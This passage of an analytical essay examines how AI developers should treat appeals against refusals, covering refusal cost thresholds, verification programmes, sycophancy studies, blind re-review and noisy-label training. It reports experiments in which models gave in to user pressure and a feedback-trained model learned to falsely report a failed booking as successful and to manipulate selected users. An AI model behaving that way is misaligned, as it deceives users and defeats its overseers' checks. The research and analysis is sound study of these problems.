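The threshold from the first section applies to that choice. Let *p* now be the probability that someone asking the question intends harm, *H* the harm from answering such a person, and *B* the loss from refusing an honest one. The developer should refuse everybody when *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

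If *H* is 1,000 times *B*, the threshold is 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. Suppose that one in 500 people who send the nurse's question intends harm. Answering 500 such requests leads to one harm of 1,000*B*, while refusing them deprives 499 honest people of *B* each. The system should refuse, although 99.8% of the people it refuses are honest.

If everyone appeals, 499 of every 500 appeals come from honest people, and the reviewer would be right to believe nearly all of them. Yet granting every appeal would do twice as much damage as granting none. A reviewer who considers only whether the appellant seems honest will reverse almost every correct refusal of this kind.

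### What "I'm a nurse" proves

An uncheckable claim is still evidence if honest people make it more often than people who intend harm. Without the claim, the odds of harm are 1 to 499. The threshold for answering corresponds to odds of 1 to 1,000, so the claim justifies an answer if honest senders are at least about twice as likely to make it. That condition is easy to meet at first, because few poisoners would think of posing as a nurse.

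Training a model to accept a claim that anyone can easily make can destroy the claim's value as evidence, because harmful senders learn to make it too. Suppose 30% of the honest senders are health workers who mention their job, and every harmful sender now claims to be one to get an answer. Of 500 requests, about 150 honest ones and the single harmful one include the claim. The probability of harm among them is about 0.7%, more than three times what it was for the bare question.

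The problem is worse where honest work involves dangerous materials. Anthropic's August post on Fable 5's biology safeguards gives the examples of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to prevent, and captopril, a blood pressure drug whose developers isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers exploit this overlap between honest and dangerous work to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If so, even a detailed appeal describing a plausible research project is weak evidence.

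### What the formula leaves out

*H* should include only the harm that an answer adds to what the person could have done anyway. Anthropic calls capabilities that someone couldn't find elsewhere "uplift", and it blocked almost all biology questions at launch mainly because Fable 5 might provide a lot of it. The nurse's question is different because a poisoner can find the answer in a library.

But the nurse can also find the information elsewhere. If easy availability cuts both *H* and *B* by nine tenths, the stakes are smaller but the threshold is the same. Availability favours answering only if it reduces *H* by a larger proportion than *B*. That may be true here, since a nurse at a bedside needs the answer now and someone planning a poisoning has time to look it up. It is less clear for a person in a suicidal crisis, for whom a delay might matter a great deal.

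*B* also depends on what the user gets when a request is refused. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to a weaker model, so the user loses only the difference between the two answers. If that halves *B*, it also nearly halves the threshold, so a milder form of refusal justifies refusing more often.

The formula also adds up losses without accounting for who bears them. After the August update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. A virologist meets the block every day, while most users never do. The total can therefore favour refusing even if the same few people bear nearly all the losses.

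Finally, nobody knows *p*. In an audit of 1,000 requests, a developer would expect about one harmful request if *p* were at the threshold and two if it were twice that, a difference far too small to detect. Reviewers also can't see intentions. The formula is more useful for showing what an appeal would have to prove than for setting a filter.

### Wider access for one person

Proof of identity lets a company treat some people differently without changing what it does for everyone else. Suppose that one in 500 people who claim to be nurses intends harm, and that a registration check passes 90% of the honest ones and 1% of the harmful ones. About one in 45,000 of those who pass intends harm, far below the threshold, so the company can answer them and still refuse the same question when it comes without proof. About one in 51 of those who fail intends harm, and the rest are honest.

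This kind of check establishes who someone is and what job they have, but not why they want the answer. Some professionals misuse their position, and accounts get stolen. Companies therefore monitor verified users and can withdraw their access.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers since October 2026. They relax the cybersecurity safeguards on the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

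| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply | Evidence besides identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | A description of the security work; organisations also attest to basic account security |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | For a testing firm, an accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw; for an in-house team, proof of a security programme and of the testers' skill |
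| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and an account of what the tier below doesn't allow |

Anthropic asks for more proof as the permitted work becomes more dangerous, and it reviews every application for the top tier together with the US government. It prefers facts it can check to applicants' claims. Applicants should link to public registries or certification directories, since a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Some requirements, including those on account security, still depend on the applicant's word.

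Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. This is close to the rule of reopening a case only for new evidence, but Anthropic doesn't say it turns away people who resubmit the same file.

The permission also doesn't extend to the applicant's other organisations, and firms that want to use it for their customers need separate approval. The biology safeguards still apply. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent remain forbidden in every tier. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

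Its counterpart for biology is newer. In August 2026, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus-class models while it set up an access programme with the US government. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak Trusted Access, was previously called Trusted Access for Cyber. Under the old name, OpenAI offered verified defenders more precise safeguards on GPT-5.5 and required stronger verification for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate model with the most permissive behaviour. According to OpenAI, the current version has two tiers. Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches, and individuals can apply for it. Red covers advanced security assessments and is for organisations. OpenAI considers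 the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red. The same proof therefore gets a user less on the more capable model, which is consistent with the formula if *H* rises with capability. In OpenAI's coding app, reduced refusals are also off by default, and an approved user has to turn them on for a request.

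OpenAI has a special access programme for vetted life science institutions, which takes into account their biosafety and security controls. The company admits that its standard safeguards cause considerable difficulty for some researchers doing beneficial work.

These programmes leave out many honest people. An independent penetration tester can't apply for the higher tier at either company, and a hospice nurse with one question is unlikely to apply at all. But the programmes show how to train on a conversation with a verified user. The training example has to include the user's access level along with the request. If a developer leaves it out, an exploit that the system rightly wrote for an approved testing team becomes an example of writing exploits for anyone who asks.

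### When the transcript ends in surrender

Suppose the nurse argues with the model itself, and it gives in. The transcript contains her question, a refusal, her objection and an answer. Training the model to produce that answer raises the probability of answering given everything before it, including the objection. Successful objections about vaccines, software flaws and painkillers have little in common except that the user objected and then got help, and a collection of them contains no cases in which the model was right to keep refusing. So the easiest pattern to learn from thousands of these transcripts is to help after an objection.

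Models already give in to user pressure to some extent. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models from different developers, with extended reasoning switched off. Each model answered a question, and then the user pushed a particular answer three times, more firmly each time. When the question had a known answer, the user pushed a wrong one.

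| Kind of question | Model ended up adopting the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting the user takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested political questions | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The choice of pressure tactic hardly mattered. Plain repetition worked 15.0% of the time, and fallacious arguments and emotional appeals worked slightly less often. By the researchers' measure, the kind of question explained about 54 times as much of the variation as the tactic did.

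On the harder puzzles, models conceded in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve, compared with 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could. When Yang and colleagues let two of the models reason at full length, neither conceded on any of the harder puzzles.

More reasoning won't help a model decide whether the person typing is a nurse. In that respect her claim is like the questions without a checkable answer, where the models held out far more often if their training covered the subject. Training discourages models from inventing figures or taking political sides, but no such rule applies to personal choices. (Agreeing with someone about a personal choice is often harmless, so the 77% isn't an error rate.)

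*SPINE* (2026) provides similar evidence that is closer to refusals. It tested models under pressure over many turns and found that they resisted unethical requests more than false factual claims. It attributes the difference to harmlessness training, which penalises a model for endorsing stereotypes, whereas no equivalent training teaches it to defend a fact against a persistent user. If that is right, harmlessness training already makes refusals fairly robust, and training on transcripts in which models give in would weaken that effect.

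Some models give in to pushback much more often than others. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) challenged three small open models, without offering any argument, on questions they had shown they knew. The models abandoned their answers in 0.8%, 10.7% and 38.6% of cases.

### Pushback that helps

A model is sometimes right to give way when a user objects. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions, then told them only that their answer seemed wrong, whether or not it was. With space for a long reply, the model Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. When Lee cut the replies to 96 tokens, a few sentences at most, the gain disappeared.

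Pushback raises overall accuracy if the share of right first answers is below a threshold, which is the correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates. For Qwen3-4B, the threshold is 76%. The same rule can be applied to the earlier example of a million refusals, though refusals may behave quite differently from multiple-choice answers. Since 95% of those refusals were correct, the share of correct decisions would fall by about 11 points if every user pushed back. Among the refusals that users appealed, only 66% were correct, so the share would rise by about 6 points.

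That counts both errors equally. At these rates, giving way to users who appeal reduces total damage only if a wrongful answer is less than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. In the nurse's case, the assumed ratio was 1,000.

Making the model less likely to change its answers isn't a good fix either. Lee found that telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect. Altering its internal activations could stop it abandoning right answers when it replied without reasoning, but this also cut the rate at which it corrected wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%.

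### Reviewers and plausible arguments

A model that reviews appeals faces much the same pressure as a model in conversation, because it reads a one-sided case from someone who wants the refusal reversed. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that emotional letters might not sway a reviewing model much, but a detailed and plausible argument may be harder to resist.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models exercises along with a wrong suggestion, presented in one of three ways. In one version, the suggestion came with a justification that another model had written when it got the exercise wrong on its own. Performance fell by 34% in this version, compared with 11% and 7% in the others. Some of the models that did best without suggestions were highly vulnerable to wrong ones. Anyone appealing a refusal can now use a chatbot to write this kind of justification,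 so a model that reviews appeals may need more protection from plausible misreadings of the policy than from emotional pleas.

One protection is to ask the reviewer a narrower question. To grade their experiment, Yang and colleagues used two model judges, gave them the correct answer where one existed, and told them not to solve the problem themselves. The judges' consensus matched that of human annotators on 118 of 120 test items. A company could similarly give its reviewing model the relevant rule and ask whether the request meets it, rather than whether the appeal is convincing. Agreement with human reviewers would probably be lower, though, because a refusal policy is less clear-cut than an answer key.

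### Models that learn to work on users

Training on people's reactions can also teach a model to manipulate them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried and failed to book a trip. The users disliked hearing about the failure, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage users' harmful wishes because they rewarded it for doing so.

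The model learned to give harmful encouragement even when only 2% of users rewarded it. It identified those users from cues in their character descriptions and treated everyone else properly. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A model trained on appeals could similarly learn to respond to a cue such as a job title or an insistent tone, and tests made up of plain requests wouldn't reveal it.

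The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot.

Appeals could create a similar incentive. If each reversal counts against the model's refusal, the model may learn to word refusals so that people don't appeal, for instance by claiming not to have the information. Arena voters in Pasch's study preferred that kind of refusal to one on ethical grounds.

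The experiment used models that are small by current standards and simulated users, and its feedback came from ratings, not decisions on appeals. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who judge it, so it can't tailor its behaviour to each of them. The same would be true of an independent reviewer, but not of a user who decides whether the model was right.

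### Blind re-review

A blind re-review is a second judgment of the original request by someone who sees neither the user's argument nor the first outcome. It separates the decision about the user from the decision about training.

1. The reviewer handling the appeal reads everything and decides what to do for the user.
2. Another reviewer gets the policy in force at the time and everything the system could see when it refused, and decides whether it should have answered.
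3. If the blind reviewer would have answered, the developer makes a preference pair from the original request alone, leaving out the objection and everything after it.
4. If the blind reviewer would have refused, the user keeps whatever they won, but the developer doesn't train the model to answer the bare request.

Reviewers who receive only reversed appeals will soon guess that a colleague overturned the refusal in each case. To keep reviewers blind, the company should mix in refusals that nobody appealed and requests that the system answered, which it has to review for its audit samples anyway.

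The two sets of decisions can also be used to measure persuasion. Suppose that, in appeals without new facts, reviewers who read the letter reverse 34% of refusals, while blind reviewers reverse 27% of the same ones. Apart from chance, the letters account for the seven-point gap. Some of the extra reversals may be correct, because an appellant may have noticed a line in the policy that the blind reviewer missed. To separate persuasion from valid arguments, the company can repeat the comparison on refusals it already knows were correct, where any gap beyond chance comes from persuasion alone.

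Training on original requests doesn't teach a model how to handle objections. The developer also needs conversations in which the user objects without adding anything relevant and the model politely maintains its refusal, and others in which the user points out a real mistake and the model corrects it. Training on only the first kind may make the model stubborn, and training on only the second may teach it to give in.

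Blind re-review discards less context than it might seem to, which matters because context is often what makes a request legitimate. Anything the nurse mentioned before the refusal is in the record, and so is any file the system read. What she adds afterwards can go into a separate example or support an application for wider access. The company can pass on her argument about the policy as a neutral question, such as whether the exception for medicine safety covers a question about fatal doses. Whoever writes that question could slant it, but it is far less persuasive than her letter.

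A blind reviewer also keeps the benefit of a second look. The challenge in Lee's experiment contained no new information, so the model made its corrections by reconsidering its answers, which doesn't require an argument from the user.

The burden falls on honest people whose only evidence is their own word. The nurse may get her answer on appeal, but the blind reviewer sees only a question about a fatal dose and upholds the refusal, so the system will refuse the next nurse too. The developer can still improve what the system offers instead of the dose. Explaining which signs of overdose to look for and when to call a poison centre would give the nurse most of what she needs and be of very little use to a poisoner.

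## When reviewers disagree about the right answer

Blind re-review keeps the nurse's letter out of the training decision, but blind reviewers can still disagree. Suppose the company shows her original question to five reviewers, and three would refuse while two would answer. The usual practice is to record the majority's choice as the label and discard the other votes. That is reasonable if the minority made a mistake, but reviewers can disagree for other reasons.

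*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives three causes of disagreement among people who label AI outputs as safe or unsafe. Some people misunderstand the task or do it carelessly, some interpret an unclear rule differently, and some hold different values. A majority vote treats all three the same way, but mistakes call for better quality control, unclear rules need rewriting, and differences in values need deliberation.

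None of the research on this kind of disagreement is about appeals, and only one of the studies below looks closely at refusals. The others use ratings of chatbot conversations, social media posts or film reviews.

### A 3 to 2 vote on the nurse's question

Assume again that the policy withholds fatal doses unless something in the conversation suggests a professional purpose. The two reviewers who would answer may have used last month's version of the policy, or seen the nurse's explanation because somebody forgot to remove it from the file. The company should fix the problem and ask them again. If both now refuse, the label is "refuse", just as if the vote had been 5 to 0. But if the three who refused were the ones using the old policy, the right label may be "answer", and counting votes would put their mistake into the training data.

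Now suppose nobody made a mistake, and the nurse wrote in clinical shorthand, asking for the dose in milligrams per kilogram. Two reviewers think this wording suggests a professional purpose, and three think anyone could have copied it. The policy has no rule on whether wording counts, so reviewers can't yet tell whether the refusal was wrongful, and a sixth reviewer would only add another guess. Whoever writes the policy has to settle that question, and reviewers should then decide this case again, along with any earlier cases that depended on it.

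Reviewers may also disagree because their values differ. Suppose the policy requires reviewers to weigh the benefit to honest users against the risk of harm, and all five accept that one in 500 people who ask this question intends harm. Refusing does less damage than answering only if helping that person is more than 499 times as bad as turning away an honest one. Three reviewers think it is 1,000 times as bad, and two think it is 300 times as bad. They agree about the facts and the rule, so retraining them won't produce agreement. The company could tell them which number to use, but it would then be making the value judgement itself.

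Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear rules and differences in values often overlap. For example, deciding whether clinical wording counts in a user's favor also means deciding how many nurses to refuse to stop one poisoner who has learned the jargon.

### How far people differ about safety

The DICES dataset shows how much people's judgments of the same conversation can vary. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) selected 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and had 123 people in the United States rate every one. Most labelling projects use three to five raters for each conversation. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a rating of unsafe. The researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every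 conversation the same label. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

In-house safety experts who labelled the same conversations disagreed with the majority of the raters on 34% of them. The experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in 4%. If a company replaced its expert reviewers with a crowd like this one, nearly all the changed decisions would be more lenient, even though the policy hadn't changed. The gap may be a different size for ordinary requests, because the researchers picked conversations that were likely to be contentious.

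Groups of raters also differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters did on one measure and White raters on two others. Oesterling and colleagues later found that groups differed over particular kinds of reply. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The researchers warn against using such patterns to predict what any individual will think.

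### Finding the cause of a split

Oesterling and colleagues also tried to infer raters' reasons from their labels alone, since people's own explanations cost money to collect and can be unreliable. For each DICES rater, they fitted a short set of rules based on features of the conversation, such as "the model changes the subject". They compared these rules with those fitted to the experts' labels.

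Some raters slipped by marking conversations as unsafe because of what the user said, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic, and the instructions didn't clearly cover either case. The method suggests causes but can't prove them, because a rater who dislikes a change of subject may be expressing a value. The analysis used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded, so it may overstate how common slips are among careful raters.

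A company can use the rate of close votes to check whether reviewers disagree because of independent mistakes. If each reviewer independently reverses 5% of correct refusals by mistake, a panel of five will split 3 to 2 on about 2% of them. If the company sees such splits on 15% of correct refusals about medicine doses, independent mistakes can't be the main cause.

The company can also give reviewers the same case again a few weeks later. Someone who changes their answer without new information was probably careless or guessing. If the answers are stable, the company can clarify the rule and ask once more. Any disagreement that remains is probably about values. This takes time and is not foolproof. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from error.

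Models could help find unclear rules cheaply. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree with each other much more on texts that human annotators also disagree on, which points to ambiguity in the text or the instructions. A company could have several models apply its policy to the same requests and send any they disagree on to the policy's writers before anyone appeals. Agreement among the models would be weaker evidence that a rule is clear, because they may all misread it in the same way.

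### Disputed refusals

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence on refusals. It examines two datasets of preference pairs that kept every annotator's judgment. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

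The researchers examined samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the causes, often several for one pair. The most common were matters of taste, such as length. Whether to comply or refuse was a cause in only 5% of the MultiPref sample and 4% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Reviewers disagreed more often about which of two kinds of refusal was better, in 20% of the MultiPref sample. So people who agree that a model shouldn't comply may still disagree about what it should do instead.

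Standard reward models scored the two responses in a disputed pair about as far apart as those in an agreed pair, even when Zhang and colleagues trained them on every individual vote. The researchers then built reward models that predict a spread of opinion about each response. The best of these scored 0.62 and 0.65 at identifying disputed pairs in the two collections, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The standard models scored slightly below chance.

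Using a model to break the tie introduces a bias. In disputed pairs where one response complied and the other refused, an AI judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. In 21 of the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's AI judge chose the complying response every time. These judges were comparing the general quality of answers, not applying a refusal policy, so a reviewing model with a clear policy might do better. But a company should test for this bias before using a model to settle disputes.

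### What a majority vote discards

The reviewers split 3 to 2 on the nurse's case, but a majority vote gives it the same label as if all five had agreed. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority voting treats disagreement as noise and silences minority views, especially on subjects such as safety where there is no universal truth.

Majority labels can also contradict each other. Suppose 60% of a company's reviewers would refuse the nurse's question. A random panel of five will vote to refuse 68% of the time, so two panels will reach opposite decisions about 43% of the time. The training data will then contain nearly identical requests with opposite labels, even if every reviewer is consistent.

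A soft label records how reviewers split, in this case 60% for refusing and 40% for answering. A classifier trained on soft labels learns to give disputed requests a middling score, and the developer can decide separately how to handle them. The score reflects how reviewers vote, not the probability of harm. If three of five reviewers vote to refuse, that doesn't mean the person asking is 60% likely to be dangerous, so the developer can't use the score as *p* in the cost formula.

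Soft labels also leave out who disagreed. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) kept that information by training one model with a separate output for each annotator. They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The model predicted each annotator's vote, and the majority vote among those predictions matched the real majority slightly better than a model trained on majority labels did. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 59.5 against 57.3. The results for emotions in Reddit posts were mixed, partly because many annotators had labelled too few posts for the model to learn from.

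The predicted disagreement may be more useful than the small gain in accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 0.25, it averaged 0.17 when the model was wrong about the majority's judgment and 0.05 when it was right. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest sending posts with high predicted disagreement to human moderators. This could suit appeals if each reviewer on a small team decides thousands of them.

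*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose votes count. They trained their model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. The developer describes a jury, such as six women and six men, and the model predicts how people in the pool who fit that description would vote. It draws many such juries and reports the verdict of the median one.

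The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries implied by the dataset, and they changed 14% of the classifications. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

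A jury for the nurse's question might include hospice nurses, poison centre staff and people who work in suicide prevention. The company would first need labels from all three groups, since the model can only predict the votes of people in its data. It would also have to justify how many seats each group gets, because it could often determine the verdict by choosing the jury.

### Training on labels that are sometimes wrong

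When reviewers disagree because some of them made mistakes, there is a right answer and some of the labels are wrong. A developer can correct for these errors in training without knowing which labels are wrong, provided it knows how often they are wrong.

The preference formula from the first section is the Bradley–Terry model. For scores *a* and *b*, its short form is σ(*a* − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one of the methods that skip the separate reward model. It uses β ln(π/π₀) as a response's score, where π is the probability that the model gives that response, π₀ is the same probability before this training, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. If *w* is the response labelled better and *l* the one labelled worse, the loss on the pair is

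L(*w*, *l*) = −ln σ(β ln[π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − β ln[π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)]).

Training reduces this loss by making *w* more likely and *l* less likely, relative to the starting model. If the label is wrong, training makes the worse response more likely and the better one less likely.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same known chance *e* of being flipped, with *e* below one half. Their corrected loss is

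[(1 − *e*) L(*w*, *l*) − *e* L(*l*, *w*)] / (1 − 2*e*).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the pair as labelled, weighted by the chance that the label is right. The second term is the loss on the swapped pair, weighted by the chance that the label is wrong. Subtracting this term cancels the average effect of the flipped labels. Dividing by 1 − 2*e* restores the loss to its normal size.

To see why this works, suppose A is better than B. With probability 1 − *e* the label is right, and the numerator is (1 − *e*)L(A, B) − *e*L(B, A). With probability *e* the label is flipped, and the numerator is (1 − *e*)L(B, A) − *e*L(A, B). When we average the two cases by their probabilities, the L(B, A) terms cancel and the coefficient of L(A, B) is (1 − *e*)² − *e*², which equals 1 − 2*e*. Dividing by 1 − 2*e* leaves L(A, B), the loss on the correct label.

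Correcting for wrong labels takes roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as much data, where *e* is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If 10% are wrong, it takes about 1.6 times as much, and if 40% are wrong, 25 times as much. At 50%, the labels contain no information, so no amount of data is enough.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training a small model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the preference labels. The model trained with the corrected loss scored 0.99 for positive sentiment, as high as one trained on clean labels. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, and a third version, which adds the swapped term instead of subtracting it, scored 0.83.

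That third version is equivalent to a soft label, so the sign of the second term depends on what the developer believes about the disagreement. Subtracting is right when there is one correct answer and some labels are wrong, while adding is right when people really differ and the model should learn the split. In the film review test, the researchers had flipped the labels themselves, so subtracting was bound to work better.

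A soft label can still produce a large change in behaviour. With a 60–40 split in favour of refusing, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, a common setting, fitting that difference exactly multiplies the odds of refusing rather than answering by e^4.1, or nearly 60, so a narrow vote could make the model refuse almost every time.

### Errors that differ by decision and subject

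Appeals don't fit the assumption of a single error rate. In the example of a million refusals, reviewers made different mistakes at different rates.

| | Reversed | Upheld | Share decided wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 4,500 | 500 | 10% |
| Correct refusals | 475 | 9,025 | 5% |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 9.5% | 5.2% | |

Overall, 6.7% of the labels are wrong. If the developer used that figure as *e*, the corrected data would imply that 31.9% of the appealed refusals were wrongful. The true figure is 34.5%. The uncorrected labels give 34.3% because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, so a correction based on the wrong assumption makes the estimate less accurate here.

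*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives a correction for unequal error rates. The correction uses the rates in the right-hand column, which are shares of the refusals that were actually wrongful or correct, not those in the bottom row, which are shares of the refusals that reviewers reversed or upheld. Let *m* be the share of wrongful refusals that reviewers uphold (10%) and *r* the share of correct refusals that they reverse (5%). L(answer) is the loss when the label favours answering, and L(refuse) is the loss when it favours refusing.

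- For a reversal, the corrected loss is [(1 − *r*) L(answer) − *m* L(refuse)] / (1 − *m* − *r*).
- For an upheld refusal, it is [(1 − *m*) L(refuse) − *r* L(answer)] / (1 − *m* − *r*).

When *m* and *r* are equal, both reduce to the formula of Chowdhury and colleagues. With the rates in the table, both recover the true 34.5%.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, argue that separate error rates are unnecessary. They show that if the developer randomly shuffles which response comes first, unequal errors become equivalent to equal ones. This is less convincing for appeals, where one response is always a refusal. Shuffling breaks the link between errors and response order, but errors remain linked to whether a response refuses or answers, which the model can detect.

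Error rates also vary by subject. Suppose that only 2% of appealed toxicology refusals are wrongful, and that plausible arguments persuade reviewers to reverse 30% of the correct ones. About 94% of the reversals would then be false. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) gives a formula for what DPO learns when both error rates vary from case to case. In this example, the score difference between answering and refusing would be about −0.8, when it should be −3.9. Correcting with the average rates of 10% and 5% would leave it at about −0.8, so the developer needs separate rates for toxicology.

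The company can estimate these error rates by giving several blind reviewers a random sample of decided appeals in each subject and comparing their agreed answers with the first decisions. The estimates have to be precise, because putting the 30% rate at 28% would make the corrected data imply that 5% of toxicology refusals were wrongful instead of 2%. Measuring that rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,000 correct refusals in toxicology alone. The blind reviewers may also share the first reviewers' mistakes, and no sample can reliably estimate the rate for people who supply false labels on purpose, since they can change their behaviour at any time.

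Some methods try to avoid measuring error rates. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows for uncertainty about how people's preferences split. Qu and colleagues weight each example so that the model's preferences stay the same when a request is translated into Chinese and back. This weighting may help with random errors, but if reviewers keep making the same mistake about toxicology, the model can learn it and still have the same preferences after translation.

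### Who should settle a difference of values

All of these corrections depend on each case having a right answer. When reviewers disagree about values, there is no error rate to measure, and somebody has to decide which answer to use.

The decision shouldn't be left to whichever reviewers happen to be on shift, because the next nurse with the same question might get the opposite result. A vote among more reviewers would be more stable, but the result would still depend on whom the company recruited. Experts know more about the risks, but knowing how a drug kills isn't enough to decide how many honest people should be refused in order to stop one poisoner.

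Oesterling and colleagues suggest protecting minority views by adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that the system flags anything any group considers harmful. This would work badly for a refusal policy because their method includes only rules that make a response count as unsafe, so groups could add reasons to refuse but not reasons to answer. DICES has a similar limitation, because its raters looked for harm in what the chatbot said, not in what it withheld. Neither approach would let a hospice nurse record the view that withholding dosage information is dangerous.

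Gordon and colleagues argue that developers should choose openly whose judgment a system follows. For a refusal policy, the company could ask people affected by wrongful answers or wrongful refusals, such as nurses, poison centre staff and suicide prevention workers, how they would weigh one mistake against the other. The company would still make the final decision, since it is responsible for the policy, but it should publish the decision and its reasons. Reviewers would then have a rule to apply, and later disagreements about it would come from reviewers' mistakes or gaps in the wording.

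### Leaving disputed cases out

Developers have good reason to keep disputed examples out of training until someone has decided which answer is right. Zhang and colleagues propose identifying disputed pairs so that developers can remove them or handle them separately. A model trained on the majority's choice may learn a firm preference that the reviewers never had, and apply it to similar requests. Removing these pairs would discard little ordinary preference data. Disputes over whether to comply or refuse affect roughly 2% of all MultiPref pairs and 1% of HelpSteer2 pairs, if the researchers' samples are typical. A larger share of appeals data would be lost, because nearly every pair compares complying with refusing.

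If the developer leaves a disputed case out of the training data, users will still ask the question, and the model will respond according to whatever it learned from similar requests. If the developer removes every close case, the model will also learn little about where the boundary lies. Disputed cases should therefore stay in the test set, so the developer can see how the model handles them and whether that changes after training.

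The developer can also ask reviewers to compare more than two responses. The five who split 3 to 2 over telling the nurse what dose is fatal might all prefer general safety advice to a flat refusal. Those two responses would then form a sound preference pair with a 5 to 0 vote, and the developer could train on it while the reviewers still disagree about the dose.

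## Coordinated appeals and poisoned feedback

Statistical corrections for wrong labels assume that nobody chooses which labels are wrong. Unlike a careless reviewer, someone who poisons feedback targets one subject, pushes its labels in one direction, and can change tactics when the company responds.

Coordinated appeals can be valid. If a professional association asks its members to appeal against blocks on vaccine questions, the appeals will arrive together and may all deserve to succeed. The company still has to decide each case under the policy, and it shouldn't give the subject more weight in training just because the association is large.

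There seems to be no published experiment on poisoning appeals against AI refusals. The closest studies poison votes, annotators' labels or other training data. Some of these attacks are meant to make a model answer harmful requests or a classifier block harmless ones, while others plant false facts or insecure code.

### A campaign in one subject

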